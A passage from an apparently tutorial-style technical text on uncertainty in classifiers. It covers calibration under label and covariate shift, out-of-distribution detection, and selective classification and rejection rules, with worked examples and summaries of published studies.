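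Replacing mutual information with variance fixes only one of its faults as a measure of uncertainty about a probability. Mutual information can differ between equally wide ranges. It is 0.039 bits if the probability could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.043 bits if it could be anything from 0.45 to 0.85. The variance is 0.013 for both. But the main objection to mutual information also applies to variance, which is higher when the probability is known to be either 0 or 1 (0.25) than under complete ignorance (0.083).

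### Do the two estimates separate in practice?

If the split works, some images should have high data uncertainty and low model uncertainty, and others the reverse. Mucsányi and colleagues found few signs of this when they applied the entropy split to 12 methods. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. The two estimates therefore carried much the same information.

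Some correlation between uncertainty from ambiguous images and uncertainty from a network's lack of knowledge is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, and networks learn less about what they rarely see. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45, and attributed the rest to the formulas used to estimate the two uncertainties. They also showed that estimates can be less correlated. The entropy of an ordinary network's predictions had a correlation of only 0.15 with a score for how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

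Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can also be strongly correlated, for example if a network makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous images. On CIFAR-10H, true data uncertainty and true regret had a correlation of 0.87. A high correlation between the estimates therefore doesn't alone show that they are wrong.

This answers the argument from correlation, but it doesn't show that separating the two estimates is useful. On two datasets where true regret and total expected loss clearly differed, Paplhám and colleagues looked for the best combination of each method's two estimates for deciding which cases to decline. Combining them came only 4% closer to the ideal than the better estimate alone on one dataset, and 9% closer on the other. On most of the other datasets, one score was nearly ideal for every purpose, so the results could not show whether separating the estimates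 helps.

Pretraining may contribute to the problem. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between the two kinds of uncertainty in a network built on a pretrained one, but 0.312 in a network trained from scratch. Model size may matter too. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) discusses work by Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that estimated model uncertainty became small as networks grew, even when training data were limited.

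The number of members also limits how much model uncertainty an ensemble can measure. Mutual information among M members cannot exceed log₂ M bits, so the limit for five members is about 2.3 bits. With 1,000 classes, total uncertainty can reach almost 10 bits, and most of that would be classed as data uncertainty, whatever its source.

### Are two concepts enough?

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the noise in the training labels, the spread of outcomes in the test data, the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions, or the entropy that would remain after unlimited training data. These quantities are equal only in special cases. The members' average entropy is an estimate of the entropy that would remain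 after unlimited training data, and the estimate can be poor.

Before any training, the spam model from earlier has 0.72 bits of data uncertainty and 0.28 bits of model uncertainty, or one bit in total. More data will eventually remove the whole bit if every email with the wording is spam, but none of it if half of them are. The 0.28 bits is the correct average reduction over all the frequencies that the prior allows, but it can be far from the reduction for the true frequency. Bickford Smith and colleagues found errors of this kind even in simple models for which they could compute the posterior exactly, though the errors shrank as the training data grew.

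One proposal starts from a decision and the losses its possible outcomes carry. Uncertainty is then the loss someone expects from the best available decision, and reducible uncertainty is how much they expect that loss to fall after seeing specified new data. In the clinic from the section on ROC curves, a missed disease has a loss of 19 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, so the clinic flags anyone with a risk above 0.05.

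| Two members' probabilities of disease | Mutual information | Expected cost now | Expected cost if the clinic learns which member is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.12 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the second patient, mutual information is positive, but resolving the disagreement would not help the clinic, which would flag the patient either way.

One argument for the entropy split is that mutual information works well for choosing which examples to label. Bickford Smith and colleagues agree, and in their experiments it beat total entropy at this task, although it was the worse estimate of how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. They suggest that it tracks how much a model's weights will change after the next label, which is what matters when a developer adds labels a few at a time. When Paplhám and colleagues instead chose images to label by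 their true regret, the retrained networks generally did worse than with standard scores such as entropy.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) keeps a single framework but adds a bias term that compares the model with outside data. Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to keep that comparison separate, and warn that a model's own uncertainty does not reliably indicate whether to trust the model.

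### The case against evidential networks

Evidential networks face another objection because they have to learn their model uncertainty from ordinary labels. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the loss functions are hard to optimize and may not have a unique solution. They describe the resulting model uncertainty as relative, not absolute.

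Outputs of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give a single label an average probability of 0.5, so log loss on that average is the same for both, and one label per image is not enough to determine which is right. The result therefore depends on other parts of the loss function, which the developer chooses. A higher uncertainty value may still indicate a less familiar input, but the value itself has no fixed meaning.

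*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), which applies the idea to predicting numbers, rejects the criticism that it "conflates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty" and supports this with an experiment. But in the 2026 study of molecules, an evidential network's 90% intervals contained only 41% to 81% of the true values on the datasets where the property varied smoothly. The five-member ensemble came close to 90% on only one dataset, with 84%.

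## What happens to confidence on unfamiliar data?

A classifier that is well calibrated on its test data can become badly overconfident when the data change, and the remedy depends on what has changed. Suppose a hospital uses a model to identify diseases from scans. The hospital may start using the model for screening, where far fewer people have those diseases. It may buy a new scanner that makes the same diseases look different. Or a patient may have a disease that is not among the model's classes.

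If only the frequency of a disease has changed, a short formula corrects the model's probabilities. After a change of scanner, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence, and calculating the right correction requires labelled scans from the new scanner. If a scan shows a disease the model has no class for, every answer the model can give is wrong, so the hospital needs a way to detect such scans.

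### When the class frequencies change

Many papers call this case *label shift*. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. If x is a scan and π is the prevalence, the odds that the patient is ill are

P(ill | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | ill) / P(x | healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket compares how common such a scan is among ill people and among healthy people. If each class still looks the same in the new setting, this ratio does not change, and only the second bracket does. With π₀ for the prevalence in the training data and π₁ for the new one,

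new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Model A, from the section on ROC curves, gives its high-risk group a 0.80 probability of disease, or odds of 4 to 1, at a prevalence of 50%. At a prevalence of 5%, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/19, so the group's odds of disease fall to 4/19 and its probability to 4/23, or about 0.17.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 people screened, 500 are ill and 9,500 are healthy. Model A still puts 80% of the ill people (400) and 20% of the healthy people (1,900) in its high-risk group. The share of that group who are ill is therefore 400/2,300, or about 0.17.

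| New prevalence | Corrected value of 0.80 | Corrected value of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.059 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.013 |
| 1% | 0.039 | 0.0025 |

This shifts the logit by ln(1/19) = −2.94. Platt scaling makes the same kind of shift, but here the developer calculates it instead of fitting it. With more than two classes, the developer multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities sum to one.

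A common check can miss the error completely. Without the correction, model A has a confidence of 0.80 in every prediction it makes at 5% prevalence. It is right about 17% of the people it labels ill and 99% of those it labels healthy. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so an expected calibration error (ECE) that pools the two labels is exactly zero. An evaluator has to check the two labels separately to find the fault. (The top-class condition in the first section is as strict as the other two for a two-class problem only if the evaluator does this.)

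The formula requires calibrated initial probabilities and a reasonable estimate of the new prevalence. It also assumes that each class looks the same as before, which Flores and colleagues consider reasonable in many clinical settings because the disease produces the features that the model uses. But screening may find the disease earlier, when it is harder to see. If only 60% of ill people fall in the high-risk group instead of 80%, the true frequencies are 0.14 and 0.026, so the corrected 0.17 is a little too high and the corrected 0.013 is half what it should be.

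Correcting a model's probabilities for a change in prevalence can also be a mistake. If the features cause the outcome, as smoking contributes to heart disease, a town with more smokers will have more heart disease, but the risk for a smoker of a given age may be the same as anywhere else. If so, the model's probabilities were already right, and adjusting them to the town's higher prevalence would make them too high.

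### When the inputs change but the classes stay

When the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, often called *covariate shift*, no formula gives the right probabilities. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared how well an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods perform under such shifts. Its image tests applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs at five strengths.

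Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clear and slightly distorted images, but its ECE rose significantly on badly distorted ones. It still left the image networks better calibrated than no correction. Another test used a dataset of 37 million online advertisements and simulated change by replacing some of the categories that describe each example with random ones. In that test, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

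Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members were enough for most of the gain. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its results under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more weights. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the best method was instead stochastic variational inference, which learns a range for each weight rather than a single value. But it was hard to get working on ImageNet or text, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that rankings on MNIST do not reflect those on other datasets.

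Those networks are now old, and artificial blur only roughly imitates the changes in data that hospitals encounter. Later work by Minderer and colleagues and by Hekler and colleagues found newer designs that stayed better calibrated on distorted photographs. In the broadest test on natural changes, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks. They tested the models on mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different staining procedure, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from other patient populations, photographs from new places, and subgroups of familiar classes that were absent from training.

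Starting from a foundation model helped most consistently. A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data for developers to adapt to their own tasks. The study used several, including CLIP and DINOv2. Classifiers fine-tuned from these models were substantially better calibrated on changed data than classifiers trained from scratch, with every recalibration method tested. From a separate comparison of model sizes, the researchers attributed the gain to pretraining rather than network size. Recalibration still improved the fine-tuned models.

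For single models, the best addition was photographs of textures, which the researchers mixed into the held-out data used for recalibration, about one for every ten ordinary images. The textures were unrelated to any of the tasks, yet they improved calibration on changed data, even for medical scans. With them, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a newer method that is designed for such changes and sets a separate temperature for each image. When all the methods used the textures, the differences between them were not statistically significant.

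A likely explanation is that the textures lower confidence on all images. Suppose a ten-class network is 90% accurate on 1,000 held-out images. On 100 textures with random labels, it would be right about 10% of the time by chance, so its accuracy on the mixture is 910/1,100, or 83%. If the network is equally confident on both kinds of image, matching its average confidence to its accuracy on the mixture gives 0.83 instead of 0.90.

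| Images | Accuracy | Gap without textures | Gap with textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 0 | 7 points underconfident |
| From a new scanner | 80% | 10 points overconfident | 3 points overconfident |

These figures are invented and assume that confidence does not fall on the new scanner's images, but Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off on five of the eight datasets. Methods that improved calibration under shift tended to worsen it on familiar data, sometimes substantially. A hospital that expects no change in its scans would therefore make its model's calibration worse by adding the textures.

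The textures often hurt ensembles, on both familiar and changed data, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and the textures can lower it too far. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend temperature scaling each member before averaging. The last section instead advised fitting the temperature to the averaged probabilities, and Roschewitz and colleagues' results mostly support that on familiar data. But averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, so when the data change, accuracy can drop somewhat before the ensemble becomes overconfident. Ensembles of three fine-tuned foundation models, with each member scaled first, gave the best calibration overall.

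Developers who cannot recalibrate can combine label smoothing with entropy regularization during training. Without recalibration, this combination had the lowest ECE on changed data for seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique alone was as consistent. After recalibration, no training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

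### Satellite images under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), a study of satellite and aerial images, reported much worse results. The researchers took 16 image encoders, kept their weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top of each. Eight were geospatial foundation models, seven had been trained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters. The researchers then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels. They had also reviewed 152 papers on geospatial foundation models and found that none reported a calibration measure.

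On clear images, the geospatial and general-purpose encoders performed equally well, with accuracies of about 84% and ECEs under 0.04. Average accuracy fell to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest. Confidence fell much less, and ECE at the highest level ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. The heaviest cloud covers the whole image, so some errors are to be expected, but a calibrated classifier would give low probabilities. Almost all of these classifiers became more overconfident.

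The ranking of encoders by calibration on clear images barely predicted their ranking under cloud. The rank correlation between the two was 0.07 at the middle severity level. With 16 encoders the estimate is imprecise, but the correlation weakened as severity increased under all three kinds of corruption.

The usual corrections did little. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images, changed the geospatial encoders' ECE at the middle level of cloud from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped somewhat at that level but left large errors, and they made one encoder's calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over possible functions instead of a single one, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

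This seems to contradict Roschewitz and colleagues on both foundation models and ensembles, but the experiments differ. Roschewitz and colleagues adapted whole networks and compared them with networks trained from scratch, whereas Lehmann and colleagues adapted only the last layer and compared one kind of pretraining with another. Lehmann and colleagues' ensembles combined five linear classifiers on the same frozen encoder, so if cloud makes the encoder's features misleading, all five are likely to make the same mistakes.

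The geospatial encoders had higher ECE than the general-purpose ones in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. Their features also changed less when images were corrupted, and Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this kept the classifier's confidence too high. The evidence is a correlation across encoders that also differ in design and size, and Panopticon was the least overconfident of all even though its features also changed little. The finding is still a reason not to judge an encoder by how stable its features are, since features that are unaffected by cloud are useful only if they keep the information about what is underneath.

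### Why the softmax has no answer for an unknown class

In both cases so far, one of the model's classes is correct. If the input belongs to none of them, the softmax still divides all the probability among the known classes, as it did when the iris classifier was given a rose.

The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which might have helped to identify unfamiliar inputs. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.665, and so do logits of −8, −9 and −10, because only the differences between the logits within each set matter. The second set could mean that the input resembles none of the three classes.

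Ordinary networks do not reliably report low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, so users may get no warning that an input is unfamiliar. ReLU networks, a very common kind, are built from units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence of these networks approaches 1 as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

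1. As long as no unit switches between passing on its input and outputting zero, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into regions, with one linear formula per logit in each.
2. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region never returns to it. If we multiply all the values of an input by a growing number α, the input must eventually stay in one region.
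3. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The logit that rises fastest pulls further and further ahead of the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose that in the outermost region, one class's logit exceeds the other's by 0.5α − 1. The confidence is 0.50 at α = 2, 0.98 at α = 10 and 0.9999 at α = 20. If the logits are divided by a temperature of 2, the network still reaches about the same confidence, but further out. The only exception is a region where two classes have exactly the same weights, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

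A radial basis function network becomes less confident far from its training data. Each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, so far away all the logits approach zero and the classes become equally probable. Unlimited confidence far from the data is therefore a result of a classifier's architecture, not of classification itself.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and cannot be scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up random noise until a network had 99.9% confidence, then moved the pixel values back into the allowed range. Networks with ordinary training still gave between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) had earlier produced "fooling images", which people cannot recognize but deep networks classify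 with high confidence. Someone has to search for such images, so they show that this kind of error is possible but not how often it happens by accident.

Ordinary photographs of classes the network wasn't trained on cause a milder version of the problem. The table gives average confidence for a network that Hein and colleagues trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and for two versions trained on batches that were half noise. Training rewarded these two versions for giving all classes equal probability on the noise images. One version used the noise unchanged, while the other first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible.

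| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, known classes | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100, other classes | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Training on noise greatly reduced confidence on house numbers without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10. It did not reduce confidence on the photographs in CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training images. That limits its value in practice, because a clinic's model is more likely to be given a case of an unfamiliar disease that resembles the known ones than a picture of random pixels. The theorem still holds after this training. Scaling noise by a median factor of 45 raised confidence to 99.9%, compared with a factor of 8 for the ordinary network.

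### Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer can score how familiar each input seems and reject inputs that score too low, rather than trying to make every probability low. Researchers call this *out-of-distribution detection*. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, or *maximum softmax probability*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016.

The *energy score* uses the information that the softmax discards:

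energy = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, and logits of −8, −9 and −10 give 7.6, so a detector that rejects high energies can separate two inputs with identical confidence. But log loss depends only on the differences between logits, so training does not directly lower all the logits on unfamiliar inputs. Whether they fall depends on chance or the architecture.

Other detectors use the network's *features*, the numbers that its second-last layer passes to the last one. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input's features e are from the average features μ of the nearest class, relative to how much features normally vary:

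distance = min over classes of (e − μ) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)ᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a difference of 1 in the first adds 1 to the distance, while a difference of only 0.3 in the second adds 9.

In *outlier exposure*, the developer also trains the network on images from outside the known classes, adding a term to the loss that is lowest when the network gives all classes equal probability on those images. The developer can then use the network's confidence as the score for detecting unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues' training is similar but uses noise instead of real images.

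Researchers compare detectors by AUC, treating familiar and unfamiliar inputs as the two classes. They may instead set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. A detector whose score is unrelated to familiarity would accept 95% of those too.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how often detectors accept unfamiliar images as familiar, using 14 image networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. Detectors based on confidence, entropy, the largest logit or energy accepted over 60% of unfamiliar images on average. Li and colleagues also report that maximum softmax probability remains highly competitive with the many methods introduced since 2016, even on newer benchmarks that separate unknown classes from changed images.

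When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans show an unknown disease, and a detector accepts as familiar 60% of these and 95% of the rest. It flags 40 unfamiliar scans and 495 familiar ones, so only 7% of its alarms are correct, and it misses 60 of the 100 scans that show the disease.

Text classifiers can do even worse. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate on familiar data, but detectors based on its uncertainty accepted over 95% of the examples in one unfamiliar dataset, SNLI, and over 92% in another, QNLI. The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks because that dataset uses the same three labels. The model may well classify its sentences correctly, in which case accepting them would not be a mistake.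 QNLI involves a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the detectors were barely better than chance on it.

### Do the detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not solve the problem, because the detectors do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Detectors that use the logits measure uncertainty about which known class to choose, and those that use features measure whether the features are unusual. Either kind can therefore miss an input from a different distribution or flag one from the training distribution.

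A network can have low confidence on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and networks are rightly less confident about them. When Li and colleagues used logit-based detectors to distinguish these photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUC was only about 0.6.

An unfamiliar input can also produce features in the network that resemble those of familiar inputs. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.537 at identifying the dogs as unfamiliar, little better than guessing. Training did not require the network to learn features that separate cats from dogs, because it could distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks without them.

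To estimate how much of the error comes from missing features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors can't be trained this way, because nobody has examples of the unfamiliar images beforehand. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from a set of similar but unknown classes. With features from the largest network they tested, which was pretrained on images from the internet, its AUC was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. They call this remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because a non-linear classifier, or one that also used earlier layers, might do better.

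The second experiment on features is more convincing. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar dataset made the detector worse on others. The network often contained the information needed to recognize unfamiliar images, but the detector had no way to select the relevant part.

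The objection also applies to Bayesian methods and ensembles, because model uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, no uncertainty about the weights would remain, but a picture of a cat would still be unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to these three classes, detection of unfamiliar images got worse with more training data and approached that of an ordinary network. This fairly challenges the claim that model uncertainty is the principled measure of unfamiliarity. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were more uncertain than other methods on newsgroup topics absent from training. The two findings are compatible because real training sets are finite, so some model uncertainty remains.

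Adding a class for "anything else" works if the developer can predict roughly what will turn up. This is possible in a factory that sorts three products and occasionally receives a fourth, but not for a self-driving car. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

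Another idea is to model the familiar data directly and reject inputs that have a low probability under that model. This is not always the best way to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, as a one-dimensional example extended from one in the same paper shows. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones have the same spread but a mean of 2. Rejecting the least probable values, which are those furthest from 0, gives an AUC of 0.86. Rejecting the largest values gives 0.92, even though this accepts very negative values, which are also unlikely under the model.

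If the unfamiliar inputs have a mean of −2 instead, the AUC of the second rule drops to 0.08, while the first still gets 0.86. So even a perfect model of the familiar data does not determine the best detector. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar also depends on how likely that input is among unfamiliar inputs, and nobody can learn this from familiar data alone.

Detectors can still be useful. In Hein and colleagues' ordinary network, confidence separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUC of 0.85, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on more varied images generally improves detection. A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be informative if that quantity usually correlates with the right one. Lehmann and colleagues found that confidence failed under cloud and suggest looking for warning signs in the features instead. A developer who follows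 this advice should test the detector on classes close to the known ones, because the experiment with dogs shows that success on house numbers or noise is weak evidence of success on similar classes.

Training a model to reject unfamiliar inputs can also make it worse at classifying them. Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, using other photographs as outliers. It became better at detecting most unknown classes, but its accuracy dropped on ordinary test images, and by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes. Hein and colleagues saw no such loss on ordinary test images when they trained on noise, perhaps because noise has so little in common with real photographs. The hospital with the new scanner wants its model to recognize the same diseases in slightly different pictures, and a model trained to have low confidence on anything different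 will be worse at this.

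## When should a classifier decline to answer or give several answers?

The classifiers discussed so far must choose one class for every input. In *selective classification*, the model may decline to answer, usually so that a person can decide instead. In *conformal prediction*, it returns a set of classes that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Overconfidence can make a selective classifier answer cases it should have declined, but conformal prediction still guarantees the chosen rate when the model is overconfident.

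### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and referring a case to a person costs 0.1. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is at least as cheap as referring when

1 − p ≤ 0.1, which means p ≥ 0.9.

If an error carries a loss of E and a referral a loss of R, a classifier should refer any case where its confidence is below 1 − R/E. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so referral is never worthwhile when R is more than half of E.

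Chow also linked the error rate to the referral rate. If a clinic raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.91, each newly referred case had a 9 to 10% chance of being misclassified, so 100 extra referrals prevent nine or ten errors. Adding up such steps gives the error rate from the referral rates, without labelled cases.

All of this assumes the probabilities are accurate. The spam filter in the first section was right on only 88% of the emails in its top band, where its average confidence was 0.97. The table applies the costs above to the filter's 1,000 emails.

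| Policy | Answered | Errors | Referred | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 237 | 0 | 237 |
| Answer if confidence is at least 0.9 | 450 | 54 | 550 | 109 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The expected cost of Chow's rule, calculated from the filter's confidence, was about 68. The actual cost was 109, more than it would have cost to have a person read every email.

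Recalibration would lower the whole top band to 0.88, and the filter would refer everything. To do better, the filter needs scores that separate the emails within the band. If it is right on 95% of one half and 81% of the other, answering only the first half lowers the cost to about 89.

In *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Fumera and colleagues (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. This helps if, for example, a confidence of 0.97 is nearly always justified for "not spam" but often too high for "spam".

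### The curve of error against answer rate

Costs are often hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding what it costs for an autopilot to hand control back to the driver. Researchers therefore often plot the error rate among answered cases against the *answer rate*, the share of cases the classifier answers. (Many papers call this share "coverage", a word that has another meaning in conformal prediction.)

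To draw the curve, we sort the cases by confidence and answer one more at each step. The classifier in this invented example gets eight of ten cases right.

| Confidence | Correct? | Answer rate | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.98 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.97 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.96 | no | 40% | 25% |
| 0.95 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.94 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.92 | yes | 70% | 14% |
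| 0.91 | yes | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.85 | no | 90% | 22% |
| 0.70 | yes | 100% | 20% |

The area under the curve is the average of the last column, 0.13. Lower is better. Placing both errors last would give 0.03, and a random order would give 0.20 on average.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, but Chow's threshold depends on their values. With a threshold of 0.9, this classifier answers eight cases and gets one wrong. The total cost is 1.2, compared with 1.0 for referring all ten. If there are two classes, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.91 and one of 0.98 to 0.875. The order and the curve stay the same, but the classifier now answers only one case at the 0.9 threshold.

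A model's confidence scores can also be calibrated without showing which answers are more likely to be correct. For the filter that labels every email "not spam" with 0.8 confidence, Chow's rule makes the best decision the scores allow, but declining some emails does not reduce the expected error rate on the rest, because every email has the same score.

### Setting the threshold from outcomes

A developer who has labelled held-out cases doesn't need to treat the confidence values as actual probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv used confidence only to rank the cases, and chose the threshold for answering by checking which labelled cases the classifier got right. The user sets the highest acceptable error rate and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The algorithm then searches for a threshold that lets the classifier answer as many cases as possible within those limits.

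At each threshold it tries, the algorithm counts the errors among the answered held-out cases and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If m cases contain e errors, the upper limit b is the solution of

Σⱼ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to e.

The left side is the chance of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate is b, and δ is the acceptable risk that the limit is too low. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with δ = 0.001, the algorithm would need 688 answered cases without a mistake. The algorithm divides δ among the thresholds it tries. With 5,000 held-out cases, it tries 13 thresholds, which raises the requirement to about 940 answered cases.

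The table shows some of the 2017 results. Each guarantee held with a probability of at least 99.9%, and the test data were separate from the cases used to set the threshold.

| Dataset and network | Target error | Error on test data | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.1% | 44.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 9.4% | 59.5% |
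| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 4.7% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10% | 9.9% | 65.0% |

These networks are old, and better ones would answer more cases, but the experiment still shows that a possibly overconfident network can be a useful selective classifier. Plain softmax confidence and Monte Carlo dropout performed nearly identically on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, when each method answered 60% of the photographs, the error rate was 10% with softmax confidence and more than 20% with dropout.

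The guarantee covers the average error among answered cases, and it holds only if later cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The classifier may still answer too few cases to be useful. If its confidences rank cases badly, there may be no threshold that meets the target.

### Areas that overweight a few errors

The area under the error curve is the most common summary of selective classification, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. With ten cases ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds 0.29 to the area, one in fourth place adds 0.11, and one in last place adds 0.01. The error in first place adds so much because it is the only case answered at the first step and one of only two at the second.

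As a result, a classifier that is worse in every respect can score better on the area. In the table, the AUC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from errors.

| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Places of the errors | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Usual area (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Corrected area (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.18 |

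The corrected area comes from dividing the number of errors at each step by all ten cases instead of only the answered ones. It is the average share of all cases that the classifier answers wrongly. An error in first place then adds 0.10, and the amount falls evenly to 0.01 in last place. For a large test set with accuracy a, this area equals

(1 − AUC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

so better accuracy or better ranking always improves it.

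Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Switching to the corrected area changed the three top-ranked scores on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, the usual area ranked a dropout score above one from a method called Deep Gamblers, even though Deep Gamblers had better accuracy and ranking. Deep Gamblers placed lower because of a handful of confident errors out of 446. Both methods made their most confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so the usual area may partly measure mistakes in the labels.

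This is a convincing case for using the corrected area to compare methods in general. Once a hospital has chosen a threshold, it has little use for either area. It needs to know how many cases the classifier answers at that threshold and the error rate among them, and Traub and colleagues accept using those two rates for this purpose.

### Why real classifiers fall short of the ideal

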